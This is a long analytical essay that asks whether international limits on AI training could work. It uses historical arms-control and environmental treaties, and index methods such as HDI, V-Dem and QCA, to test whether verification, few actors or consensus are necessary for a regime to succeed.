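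Even two people who are both thinking of a limit on training runs may have different limits in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that current methods can find a large data centre but may not work on a facility the size of one rack of computers. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post announcing that paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments cannot enforce it. Suppose verifiability is 0.6 for the largest runs and 0.2 for runs that fit in one rack. With the other readings unchanged, the average for the lower limit is 0.4, so AI fails under both rules.

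Specific terms can also help people who expect different futures. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan complain that "pacing", the current word for deliberately slowing AI development, is vague. They suggest concrete thresholds for how far AI companies may automate their own research. A limit that applies only if AI reaches a threshold gives people who expect that soon the protection they want, and those who doubt it will ever happen give up little by accepting the limit.

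Two people who have the same regime in mind can compare readings, but they should check that each condition means the same thing to both of them. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* maintains that experts agree that action is needed and that verification is possible, and that the remaining question is whether countries can reach an agreement. If consensus meant agreement among experts, an assessor who accepted this might score consensus at 0.8. AI would then average 0.7 and clear every floor. For a US–China agreement, though, the two governments are the parties that matter, and experts' views count only as far as they influence those governments.

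Suppose an optimist averages the original readings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, while a pessimist uses floors and gives AI 0.3 for verifiability, 0.7 for actor number and 0.2 for consensus. Each person then applies their own rule to the other's readings.

| | Optimist's readings | Pessimist's readings |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a pass mark of 0.5 | 0.53, passes | 0.40, fails |
| Floor of 0.4 on every condition | Fails on consensus | Fails on verifiability and consensus |

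The optimist and the pessimist disagree about both the readings and the rule, and either difference alone is enough to change the optimist's yes to a no. They would still reach opposite verdicts if new evidence persuaded the pessimist to accept the optimist's readings, or if the pessimist kept the original readings but agreed to use the average.

Most people do not have numbers in mind, but a hypothetical question can reveal which rule they use. The optimist might ask the pessimist to imagine that monitors could detect every prohibited run and that only two governments had to take part. If the pessimist still expected the agreement to fail for lack of consensus, they would be treating consensus as necessary, or giving it so much weight that nothing else could make up for its absence. With equal weights, the two perfect readings would keep the average at 0.67 or higher, even if consensus scored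 zero.

*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a forum post, calls a pause "meaningless" if nobody can detect cheating, which makes verifiability a necessary condition. AI Frontiers is much more optimistic about a slowdown, but its case also depends on each country knowing what the other's laboratories are doing. Both therefore apply the necessary-condition rule, at least to verifiability.

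The forum post and AI Frontiers appear to differ about the reading. The forum post argues that a large training run can look like ordinary data-centre activity and that better algorithms leave no physical trace. But it makes an exception for inspectors "standing behind your shoulder", roughly the access AI Frontiers proposes. Both could accept that such inspectors would catch most cheating inside known laboratories, but they might still disagree about whether the chip inventory AI Frontiers also relies on would expose hidden projects.

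Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether Washington and Beijing would ever let inspectors in. According to the forum post, nuclear treaties came after the world had seen the bomb used, whereas a pause would have to come before anyone had built a superintelligent AI. Chatham House adds that each government hopes AI will give it an advantage its rival cannot match. AI Frontiers predicts that political will would appear quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or helped terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Better detection technology would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how the two governments would respond to a crisis that has not happened yet.

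## Whether past regimes succeeded without verification, few actors or consensus

If even one past regime succeeded without verifiability, a small number of actors or consensus, the condition it lacked is not necessary for success.

*Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online guide to comparing cases, illustrates the test with data on 18 countries between the two world wars.

| | High literacy | Low literacy |
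|---|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 8 | 0 |
| Democracy collapsed | 5 | 5 |

No country with low literacy kept its democracy, so high literacy passes the test for a necessary condition. A single low-literacy country that kept its democracy would have shown that high literacy isn't necessary.

Conditions that pass the test can still differ in how useful they are for distinguishing cases. In the same data, economic development is more informative than literacy. All eight surviving democracies were in developed countries, but only two of the ten that collapsed were, so 80 per cent of the developed countries kept their democracies, compared with 62 per cent of the literate ones.

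The chapter allows for a few exceptions, since a hundred supporting cases and one contrary case would still be strong evidence. Arms control has too few cases for such a ratio, and the result also depends on how the assessor defines success.

### Verification

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security arrangements and concluded that effective verification "will likely be a necessary foundation" for any AI agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods did not.

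The Biological Weapons Convention is the team's best evidence. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but relies on members to report on themselves. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of its germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. It became known only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

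This failure is consistent with verification being necessary, but equally consistent with it being merely helpful. The arrangements with inspectors also had serious violations. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, and an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Wasil and colleagues chose arrangements for dual-use technologies, so their five cases leave out the treaties most likely to refute the claim, such as the ban on landmines.

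Inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat either. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, partly because a cheating country could still hide significant work at sites that members did not have to declare.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers better evidence that the quality of verification matters. Baker reviewed treaties to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and caught the few known attempts at serious violations.

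Weaker verification systems missed violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard inspections were designed to check the nuclear sites governments had declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Iraq came close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The agency learned of this only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in a country that accepts it.

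The best verification systems have strong records partly because states have rarely tested them. No state is known to have tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under an Additional Protocol. The inspections may deter cheating, but this record doesn't show how reliably they would detect it.

Baker measures only whether inspectors catch cheats, not whether a regime lasts. The United States withdrew from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying.

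A test of whole regimes needs a broader definition of success. Suppose a regime succeeds if most members keep its main rule for at least ten years and none is known to have secretly broken it on a large scale.

| | Formal inspections | No formal inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | INF Treaty, START I | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, landmine ban, cluster-munition ban |
| Failed | Nuclear safeguards before 1991, Iran nuclear deal | Biological Weapons Convention |

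Three treaties fall in the upper right cell, so formal inspections are not necessary for success in this sense. If the definition of success ignored large secret violations, the Biological Weapons Convention would probably move into the same cell, since most of its 187 members are not known to have built biological weapons. Lamberth and Scharre do count the ban on biological weapons as a success.

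They also consider the bans on landmines and cluster munitions successful. Both treaties require members to be open about destroying their stockpiles, but neither requires formal inspections. By late 2025, 166 countries belonged to the landmine ban and 31 did not, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Clearance continues, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

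The landmine ban has recently weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, filed to leave in 2025 and cited regional security concerns, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, although the treaty has no provision for this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

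But these five countries left because they feared Russia, a neighbour that had never joined, not because they had caught other members cheating. Inspecting members' stockpiles would therefore not have helped.

The landmine ban is an easy test of whether a treaty can work without inspections. States that valued mines highly could stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did, so for most of its history the treaty rarely had to restrain a member that badly wanted to cheat.

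The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms are a harder test, because each side had good reason to fear the other. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped both countries' long-range missiles and, through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, their defences against missiles. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it feared spying, so each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. According to Baker, the two governments accused each other of several violations under agreements of this type, but not of massive cheating on any treaty that both had ratified. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

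### Counting treaties without oversight

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, presented by Wan, Tefera and colleagues at an Uppsala University research event in April 2026, sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, members only have a way to raise concerns. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, about 50, are at the lowest level, which has no oversight.

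The count shows that governments often sign agreements without oversight, but not whether those agreements worked, because the 128 would include a treaty even if every member ignored it.

A list of agreements also leaves out the ones that governments tried and failed to reach. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify, and the superpowers never agreed on one. If poor verifiability often stops governments from signing, a list of signed treaties will make verifiability look less important than it is.

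Analysts can also classify the same treaty differently. Wan and Tefera's team lists SALT among the regimes with independent inspection, but Baker's account of SALT I includes no inspectors. Using the team's classification would move SALT, the hardest test case, out of the upper right cell.

### What took the place of inspectors

In most of these successes, the parties had another way of knowing what the others were doing. In a book chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Scharre argues that inspections are "not always essential" but that transparency is. Missile-defence sites, for example, are hard to hide from satellites.

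Using a weapon in battle is also hard to hide. European powers had poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it on one another's forces, because each expected the other side to retaliate. Japan did use gas against China, which had none. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that this kind of reciprocity was the key to whether states obeyed the laws of war.

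Some regimes have held even though nobody could verify compliance well. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance without the inspections under START I. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because a larger arsenal would be expensive to maintain.

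This is a weak counterexample, because the treaty's limits officially applied for only one day and START I inspections continued for most of its life. But the agencies' reasoning supports the earlier argument that a state with little to gain from cheating needs little watching. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s had no inspectors either. Baker's case for verifying AI agreements, however, assumes that states are tempted to cheat or fear that others will.

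### Actor number

For the few-actors condition, suppose a regime succeeds if it limits or ends most of what it targets for at least ten years. The simplest version of the condition is that only a few parties should have to sign.

| | Two parties | Many parties |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, START I | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention, Montreal Protocol |
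| Failed | British and German restraint on bombing cities, talks on anti-satellite weapons | Kyoto Protocol |

The three treaties in the upper right cell are counterexamples to that version. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Baker cites a count of seven members that pursued nuclear weapons despite that promise, but none obtained them while still in the treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes, in another of the excerpts collected by AI Safety Fundamentals, that the Montreal Protocol has largely eliminated the production and use of the ozone-damaging chemicals it restricts.

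Having only two parties does not guarantee success either. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. That restraint ended after German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed.

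A more plausible version counts only the parties that a regime cannot do without. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 governments that together accounted for two-thirds or more of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. A fairly small number of companies also made most of those chemicals. China and India joined only in the early 1990s, after richer members had agreed to help poorer ones pay for substitutes.

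How many countries had to cooperate for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to succeed depends on the goal. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons mainly required the countries that sold nuclear material and equipment to follow common rules, because a buyer could otherwise go to the least strict seller. Stopping the spread completely would have required every country capable of building a bomb to refrain from doing so. The treaty slowed the spread but did not stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four now have nuclear weapons.

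The Chemical Weapons Convention depended on a few countries to destroy existing weapons. Eight members declared stockpiles, and the United States and Russia owned more than nine-tenths of the total. Preventing new weapons involves many more countries, because any country with a substantial chemical industry could probably make some. The convention therefore supports the claim that regimes succeed only when there are few producers if "producers" means countries that already have the weapon, but counts against it if the word includes every country that could make one.

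The landmine ban is a problem for either meaning, because it worked for many years without the United States, Russia or China. Its members could stop using mines regardless of what outsiders did, although the recent withdrawals show that this became harder once an outsider looked threatening. Absences do more damage to a regime if a single outsider can defeat its purpose.

### Consensus

The table includes only one part of consensus, agreement that the danger is real. A rule counts as successful here if the people or states it covers mostly follow it for as long as its makers intend.

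| | Main parties agreed about the danger | Important parties had doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Pause on recombinant DNA experiments | Montreal Protocol |
| Failed | 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, restraint on editing human embryos | American encryption controls in the 1990s |

The pause on recombinant DNA experiments is the clearest example of consensus succeeding. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the modified microbes could cause cancer in people. Many leading scientists stopped their own experiments, and a committee then asked researchers worldwide to suspend certain kinds of experiment. Some critics thought this was excessive, but university and industry laboratories complied, according to Vermeer.

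The scientists had not yet agreed on permanent rules. In 1975 about 140 people, including five scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and decided that the research should continue with restrictions. American guidelines later that year reflected their recommendations. The scientists therefore agreed about the danger before the pause, and the pause gave them time to agree on the rules. It also helped that the group was fairly small and kept to technical questions about safety.

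Scientists found it harder to govern human embryo editing, which makes changes that pass to later generations. They broadly agreed that the technique was risky, and some called for a pause in 2015. But ethical questions divided them, more groups had a stake in the outcome, and more money was involved. Other researchers knew about the work that led to the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and did not stop it.

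Governments have also failed to act together on a danger they recognised. In 1946 an American report proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that produced material for bombs. The plan had wide support because many people expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in the next major war. But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to carry it out, and the authority was never created.

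### Whether consensus came first

The Montreal Protocol shows that a regime can begin before the parties fully agree about the danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Researchers were still debating the cause when governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and much of the decisive evidence against CFCs came out over the next few months.

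Sunstein writes that several European governments, above all the United Kingdom's, were also sceptical at first and considered the ozone problem greatly exaggerated. The United States strongly supported the Montreal Protocol because its own analysis found that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would be worth the cost even if no other country did the same. Its analysis of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases found that complying would not be worth the cost to the United States even if every other party complied, and it opposed that treaty.

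The comparison suggests that a key party's interests can matter more than how widely others share its view. The Montreal Protocol also required less at first. Members agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs by half and in 1990, when the evidence was stronger, to phase them out completely.

The American government tried to control encryption before it had built a consensus. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop another government agency from funding research on codes. It also warned the organisers of a scientific meeting that their event would break the rules on arms exports. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talking to universities in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review.

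That agreement broke down over the next two decades, as banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption and companies felt excluded from the government's decisions. The export controls remained in place until the late 1990s. Vermeer thinks they probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users could still get it. If success meant only slowing the spread, the controls would count as partly successful even after most of the consensus had gone.

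In these cases, consensus and the regime affected each other, so the date at which consensus is measured can change the verdict on whether a technology can be governed. Suppose consensus on ozone was 0.5 in 1987 and 0.9 in 1990. An assessor who studied the successful regime of 1990 might conclude that governance requires consensus of at least 0.8, which would have ruled out the 1987 treaty.

Verification has grown in a similar way. Baker quotes an agency report saying that early in the history of nuclear inspections, governments would have regarded short-notice visits as unacceptable violations of their sovereignty. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. An assessor who requires the final level of access from the start may reject the kind of modest regime that would have developed into a stronger one.

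Some regimes do not even have the consent of the country they restrain. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a UN Security Council resolution led to the removal or destruction of its nuclear weapons programme, although Iraq had not decided that it would be better off without a bomb. This was possible because a coalition had just won a war against Iraq, so the case is weak evidence about agreements between great powers. But it shows that consensus among the countries imposing a regime can be enough if they have sufficient power over the target.

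### How broadly to define a condition

The counterexamples are strongest against narrow versions of the three conditions. Broader versions fit more of the record.

| Condition | Narrow version | Successes without it | Broader version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Formal inspections | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, landmine ban | Some way to learn about cheating |
| Actor number | Few signatories | Chemical Weapons Convention, Montreal Protocol | Few parties that could wreck the regime |
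| Consensus | Agreement about the danger before the regime begins | Montreal Protocol | Enough support for restraint among the parties that matter |

The broader versions may hold only because they are so easy to meet. *Analysis of necessity* warns that adding alternatives to a condition with "or" will eventually make it cover nearly every success. In a more detailed version of its data on democracy, the condition "economically developed or not urban" scores 0.96 out of 1 for how well it fits the surviving democracies. But it scores only 0.18 for relevance, because most of the countries whose democracies collapsed also met it.

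The condition "some way to learn about cheating" has the same weakness. Baker lists spies and whistleblowers among the ways of monitoring nuclear treaties. If defectors count too, the Biological Weapons Convention had a way to detect Biopreparat, since Pasechnik eventually revealed it. The condition would then be met in the failure it was supposed to explain, and it is hard to think of a regime that wouldn't meet it.

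Adding a time limit makes it possible for a regime to fail the condition. An assessor could require that parties be likely to discover a serious violation early enough to respond before the cheat gains a major advantage. Biopreparat ran for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not meet this condition. Nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991 did not meet it either. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably met it, because a national missile defence takes years to build and satellites can see much of the work.

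The recombinant DNA pause is still a possible exception, because nobody systematically checked the laboratories. An assessor could exclude it by requiring timely detection only when the parties are strongly tempted to cheat. This limit is reasonable because it follows from the explanation of why verification matters. But it also excludes many of the easy cases, including much of the landmine ban's record, and leaves mainly a few treaties between nuclear rivals. Those are too few to show that the condition is necessary, even if none of them contradicts it.

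The broader versions of the other two conditions can also be made to fit any outcome. An assessor could wait to see which countries wreck a regime before deciding which ones were essential, or decide that support for restraint was "enough" because the treaty held. To make a prediction, the assessor would have to name the essential parties in advance and say what each must do to show its support, such as admitting inspectors or giving up a planned weapon.

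A testable version of the verifiability condition might be that an agreement on AI training runs can succeed only if monitors are likely to find an undeclared run before the developer can finish it and copy the model. This would be refuted if the United States and China kept such an agreement for ten years without any such monitoring, even though both were tempted to cheat.

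## Rules that combine points with minimum requirements

An assessor who doubts that any of the three conditions is strictly necessary can use a mixed rule instead of a plain total. Under a mixed rule, strong readings can make up for weak ones, but only within limits. The driving test works this way, and researchers who compare countries or treaties have developed several other versions. The invented AI readings of 0.6 for verifiability, 0.7 for actor number and 0.3 for consensus pass on a plain average but fall below a minimum of 0.4 on consensus. The researchers' formulas give different answers for these readings.

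### A total with a veto

The simplest mixed rule keeps the weighted total, S, and adds floors for some of the conditions. A technology passes if

S ≥ T, and xⱼ ≥ fⱼ for every condition j that has a floor

where T is the pass mark and fⱼ is the floor for condition j. With floors of 0.4, AI fails only if consensus has one. Lowering the floor for consensus to 0.25 would let it pass.

The French mathematician Bernard Roy built a similar limit into ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that dates from the 1960s. These methods compare options in pairs. The analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which option A is at least as good as option B. If the total reaches a set majority, A counts as at least as good as B overall, unless B's lead on some criterion reaches a limit called the veto threshold.

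Suppose an analyst compares AI with a weapon that scores 0.5 for verifiability, 0.6 for actor number and 0.8 for consensus. AI scores higher on verifiability and actor number, which is enough to rate it at least as good as the weapon if the conditions have equal weights and the required majority is 60 per cent. But the weapon leads by 0.5 on consensus, so a veto threshold of 0.4 blocks that result. The weapon cannot be rated at least as good as AI either, because it leads on only one condition. The method leaves the two unranked, whereas a plain average would put the weapon first.

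To judge AI alone, the analyst can replace the weapon with a fixed profile, such as 0.5 on every condition. AI again meets the majority requirement, but it is 0.2 below the profile on consensus. It therefore fails if the veto threshold is 0.1 and passes if the threshold is 0.25. Against this profile, a veto threshold of 0.1 is equivalent to a floor of 0.4. The majority requirement, however, differs from a total because it ignores how far a reading exceeds the profile, so raising AI's verifiability from 0.6 to 1 would not change the result.

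### The geometric mean

A geometric mean multiplies the readings instead of adding them, then takes a root to return to the original scale:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

For AI, the product is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126, and its cube root is 0.501, barely above the pass mark of 0.5, which requires a product of 0.125. If consensus were 0.29 instead of 0.3, AI would fail. Nobody can measure consensus that precisely, so AI's score is best treated as equal to the pass mark.

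The best-known use of this formula is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to compare countries on health, education and income. UNDP took an ordinary average of the three scores until 2010, when it switched to a geometric mean. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, an article from the New York University research institute DRI, explains that the switch introduced "imperfect substitutability", meaning that the less a country has of something, the more its score benefits from an improvement. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the global rise in the index in 2025 at only 0.001.

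UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the example of Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, slightly less than the ordinary average of 0.525. The two are equal when all the scores are the same, and the gap grows as the scores become more uneven.

UNDP still lets a high score fully offset a low one within education. It takes an ordinary average of adults' years of schooling and the years children can expect, because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to enrol every child. Benin scores 0.213 for adults and 0.578 for children. If UNDP used a geometric mean here too, Benin's overall score would drop to about 0.495. An assessor of governability could copy this design by averaging the scores for different ways of monitoring a regime into one verifiability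 score, then multiplying it by the other scores.

A geometric mean stays the same if one score is divided by a number and another is multiplied by the same number. If consensus on AI fell by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, verifiability would have to rise by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, to keep the overall score the same. With a plain average, it would have to rise only to 0.7. If consensus fell to 0.15, the geometric mean would require verifiability to double to 1.2, which is above the scale's maximum.

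The formula therefore implies a minimum score for each condition. With three conditions and a pass mark of 0.5, a technology that scores below 0.125 on any condition fails even if its other two scores are perfect. For n conditions and a pass mark of T, the minimum is Tⁿ, which falls as conditions are added. With eight conditions and the same pass mark, it is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, so an assessor who wants a serious minimum would have to add one separately.

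A zero on any one factor makes the whole score zero, so the assessor has to be sure that zero means no chance of success. UNDP sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. It would be easy to set the zero in the wrong place for the number of actors. If a regime that needs two states scored 1 and one that needs ten scored 0, every ten-state regime would score 0 overall, however easy it was to verify.

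The geometric mean also commits its user to trade-offs that perhaps nobody has considered. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* criticizes UNDP for never openly discussing the money value that its index places on an extra year of life. Critics already thought this value was too low in poor countries, and the 2010 changes lowered it further. On UNDP's 2025 scales, about $364 more in annual income per person would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy in Benin. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, the figure would be about $408. In the AI example, a small gain in consensus raises the score twice as much as the same gain in verifiability, because the consensus score (0.3) is half the verifiability score (0.6).

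### Half average, half product

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, based at the University of Gothenburg, uses both adding and multiplying. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the current formula:

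E = ½ × (weighted average of the five) + ½ × (product of the five)

The average gives elected officials and suffrage a weight of one eighth each, and the other three a quarter each. The first two get less weight because a country can score highly on them just by meeting formal requirements.

Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both multiplying and adding the components. They see a reason to multiply because universal voting rights mean little if the opposition cannot run. The case for adding is that other freedoms still count when some people cannot vote. Women could not vote in Swiss national elections before 1971, but Switzerland was still less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini because people without a vote could protest, join associations and read independent media. Coppedge and colleagues give the two methods equal weight because they have no strong reason to prefer either.

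A country that scores zero on suffrage and perfectly on everything else gets 0.875 for the average and 0 for the product, so its index is 0.44. A single zero does not by itself reduce the index to zero, but it always keeps it below 0.5.

For AI, with equal weights, the average is 0.533 and the product is 0.126, so the result is 0.33. AI fails if the pass mark stays at 0.5, but that mark is now much harder to reach. A technology that scores 0.6 on all three conditions would get only 0.41, and it would need about 0.68 on each to pass. An assessor might prefer to set the mark at 0.31, the result for a technology that scores 0.5 on each condition. AI would then pass, while the weapon that three countries can build in secret, which scores zero for verifiability, would narrowly fail with 0.30.

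The pass mark matters more here than it does for V-Dem's main purpose, comparing countries. The official formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure average and a pure product. Coppedge and colleagues note that these versions differ mainly in their means, which are closer to zero when multiplication plays a larger part. UNDP avoids this problem by calculating its cut-offs with the same formula as its scores, using typical values of each indicator from 2004 to 2013. An assessor could do the same with typical readings from past regimes that held.

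V-Dem goes further in its other indexes, where electoral democracy works as a soft floor. The index of deliberative democracy, for example, is:

D = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

P is the country's electoral democracy score, and H measures how far leaders and citizens reason with one another respectfully. The team chose the exponent, 1.585, so that a country with an electoral democracy score of 0.5, roughly the minimum for a democracy, and a perfect score for deliberation would get 0.5 overall.

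If P were consensus and H verifiability, better monitoring would raise the score more as consensus grew. A gain of 0.1 in verifiability would add about 0.03 to the score when consensus was 0.3, and 0.075 when consensus was complete. Someone who thinks inspections have limited use until governments want restraint might find this more realistic than a fixed weight or a sudden cutoff.

### Different routes to success

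None of these formulas allows for the possibility that regimes succeed in different ways. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held for 30 years between two rivals that could watch each other by satellite. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments had no inspectors, but they agreed about the danger and had less reason to cheat. An assessor can treat these as separate routes, so that a regime succeeds if it has A and B, or if it has C and D. With readings from 0 to 1, the score is that of the better route, and each route is as strong as its weaker condition:

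R = max(min(A, B), min(C, D))

The four conditions are verifiability, the number of actors, consensus and a low temptation to cheat. No single condition is necessary, because a regime that lacks one can use the other of the two routes. But for some pairs of conditions, a regime must meet at least one. For example, a regime that lacks both verifiability and consensus can use neither route.

AI scores 0.6 on the first route and at most 0.3 on the second, because its consensus score is 0.3. Its result is the higher of the two scores, 0.6, so it passes. This verdict makes sense only if consensus means a shared fear of AI, because every route would require consensus if it meant willingness to sign.

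The result also depends on which conditions are paired. Suppose the assessor thinks verification works only between governments that want restraint, and so pairs verifiability with consensus, and number of actors with low temptation. The first route now scores 0.3. If low temptation scores 0.2, because both governments see large gains in leading on AI, the second route scores 0.2. AI then scores 0.3 overall and fails.

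### How researchers look for routes

Researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to search past cases for routes. They first score every case from 0 to 1 on each condition and on the outcome, where 1 means the case fully has the feature and 0 means it does not have it at all. They avoid 0.5 because it would leave unclear whether the case mostly has the feature or mostly lacks it.

The next step is a truth table, with one row for each combination of conditions that occurs. Four conditions allow 16 combinations. If two successful rows differ in only one condition, the software can drop that condition, since success came with it and without it. This leaves a shorter list of routes to success.

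Two measures describe how well a route fits the cases:

consistency = sum of the smaller of X and Y ÷ sum of X

coverage = sum of the smaller of X and Y ÷ sum of Y

X is how far a case fits the route, and Y is how far it has the outcome. Consistency is close to 1 if nearly every case on the route has the outcome. Coverage is close to 1 if the route accounts for nearly all of the outcome. A route can have perfect consistency and very low coverage if it fits only one successful case.

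Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, used QCA on 22 agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. The study, which first appeared as an article in 2024, leaves out export controls, non-proliferation treaties and humanitarian bans such as the one on landmines. It covers four conditions:

- delegation, where a third country or an international body carries out part of the agreement, such as inspections
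- national limits, which cap a country's weapons or troops
- demilitarisation, which restricts forces in a particular area
- rivalry between great powers that are parties to the agreement

Lippert based the success score on how long an agreement lasted, whether it still operates, and whether the parties went to war and, if so, why. Thirteen agreements score 1 and four score 0. The other five are in between, including the INF Treaty at 0.6 and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) at 0.4.

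| Outcome | Combination | Agreements | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Delegation, no demilitarisation, no great-power rivalry | Western European Union arms controls, Balkans | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Success | Delegation, no national limits, no great-power rivalry | Cyprus, Transdniestria, Belfast, Western European Union | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Success | Demilitarisation and great-power rivalry, no delegation, no national limits | Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux | 1.00 | 0.24 |
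| Failure | Demilitarisation, no delegation, no national limits, no great-power rivalry | Two Finnish–Russian treaties, Tartu (1920) and Moscow (1940) | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Failure | National limits and great-power rivalry, no delegation, no demilitarisation | London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval treaty, INF, CFE | 0.75 | 0.44 |

In the last row, for example, all four agreements fit the combination fully, so the sum of X is 4. Their failure scores (1 minus their success scores) are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 3. Consistency is therefore 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Failure scores for all 22 agreements add up to 6.8, so coverage is 3 ÷ 6.8 = 0.44.

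Together, the three success routes have a coverage of 0.53, which leaves almost half of all success unexplained. The two failure routes have a coverage of 0.68 and a consistency of 0.77. No condition reached the usual 0.90 threshold for necessity for success, though demilitarisation came closest at 0.80.

### Four hypotheses about treaties

Lippert proposed four pairs of conditions in advance and concluded that the evidence supported the two pairs about failure but not the two about success. Applying the consistency formula to each pair separately, with Lippert's own scores, gives a different impression.

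| Hypothesis | Lippert's conclusion | Consistency of the pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivalry and national limits lead to failure | Supported | 0.53 |
| Great-power rivalry without delegation leads to failure | Supported | 0.38 |
| Delegation and demilitarisation lead to success | Not upheld | 0.81 |
| Delegation and great-power rivalry lead to success | Not upheld | 0.70 |

Lippert counts the failure hypotheses as supported because both pairs appear in the combination that covers the naval treaties, INF and CFE. But those agreements also had no demilitarised area. Great powers without delegation succeeded at Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne and Montreux, so the pairing of great powers with no delegation goes with success more often than failure. The evidence therefore supports the whole combination better than either pair.

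The way QCA treats mixed rows weakened support for the success hypotheses. Delegation and demilitarisation occur together in Cyprus, Transdniestria and Belfast, which were all successes. They also occur together in two rows where some agreements succeeded and others did not, and the software left those rows out of the success routes.

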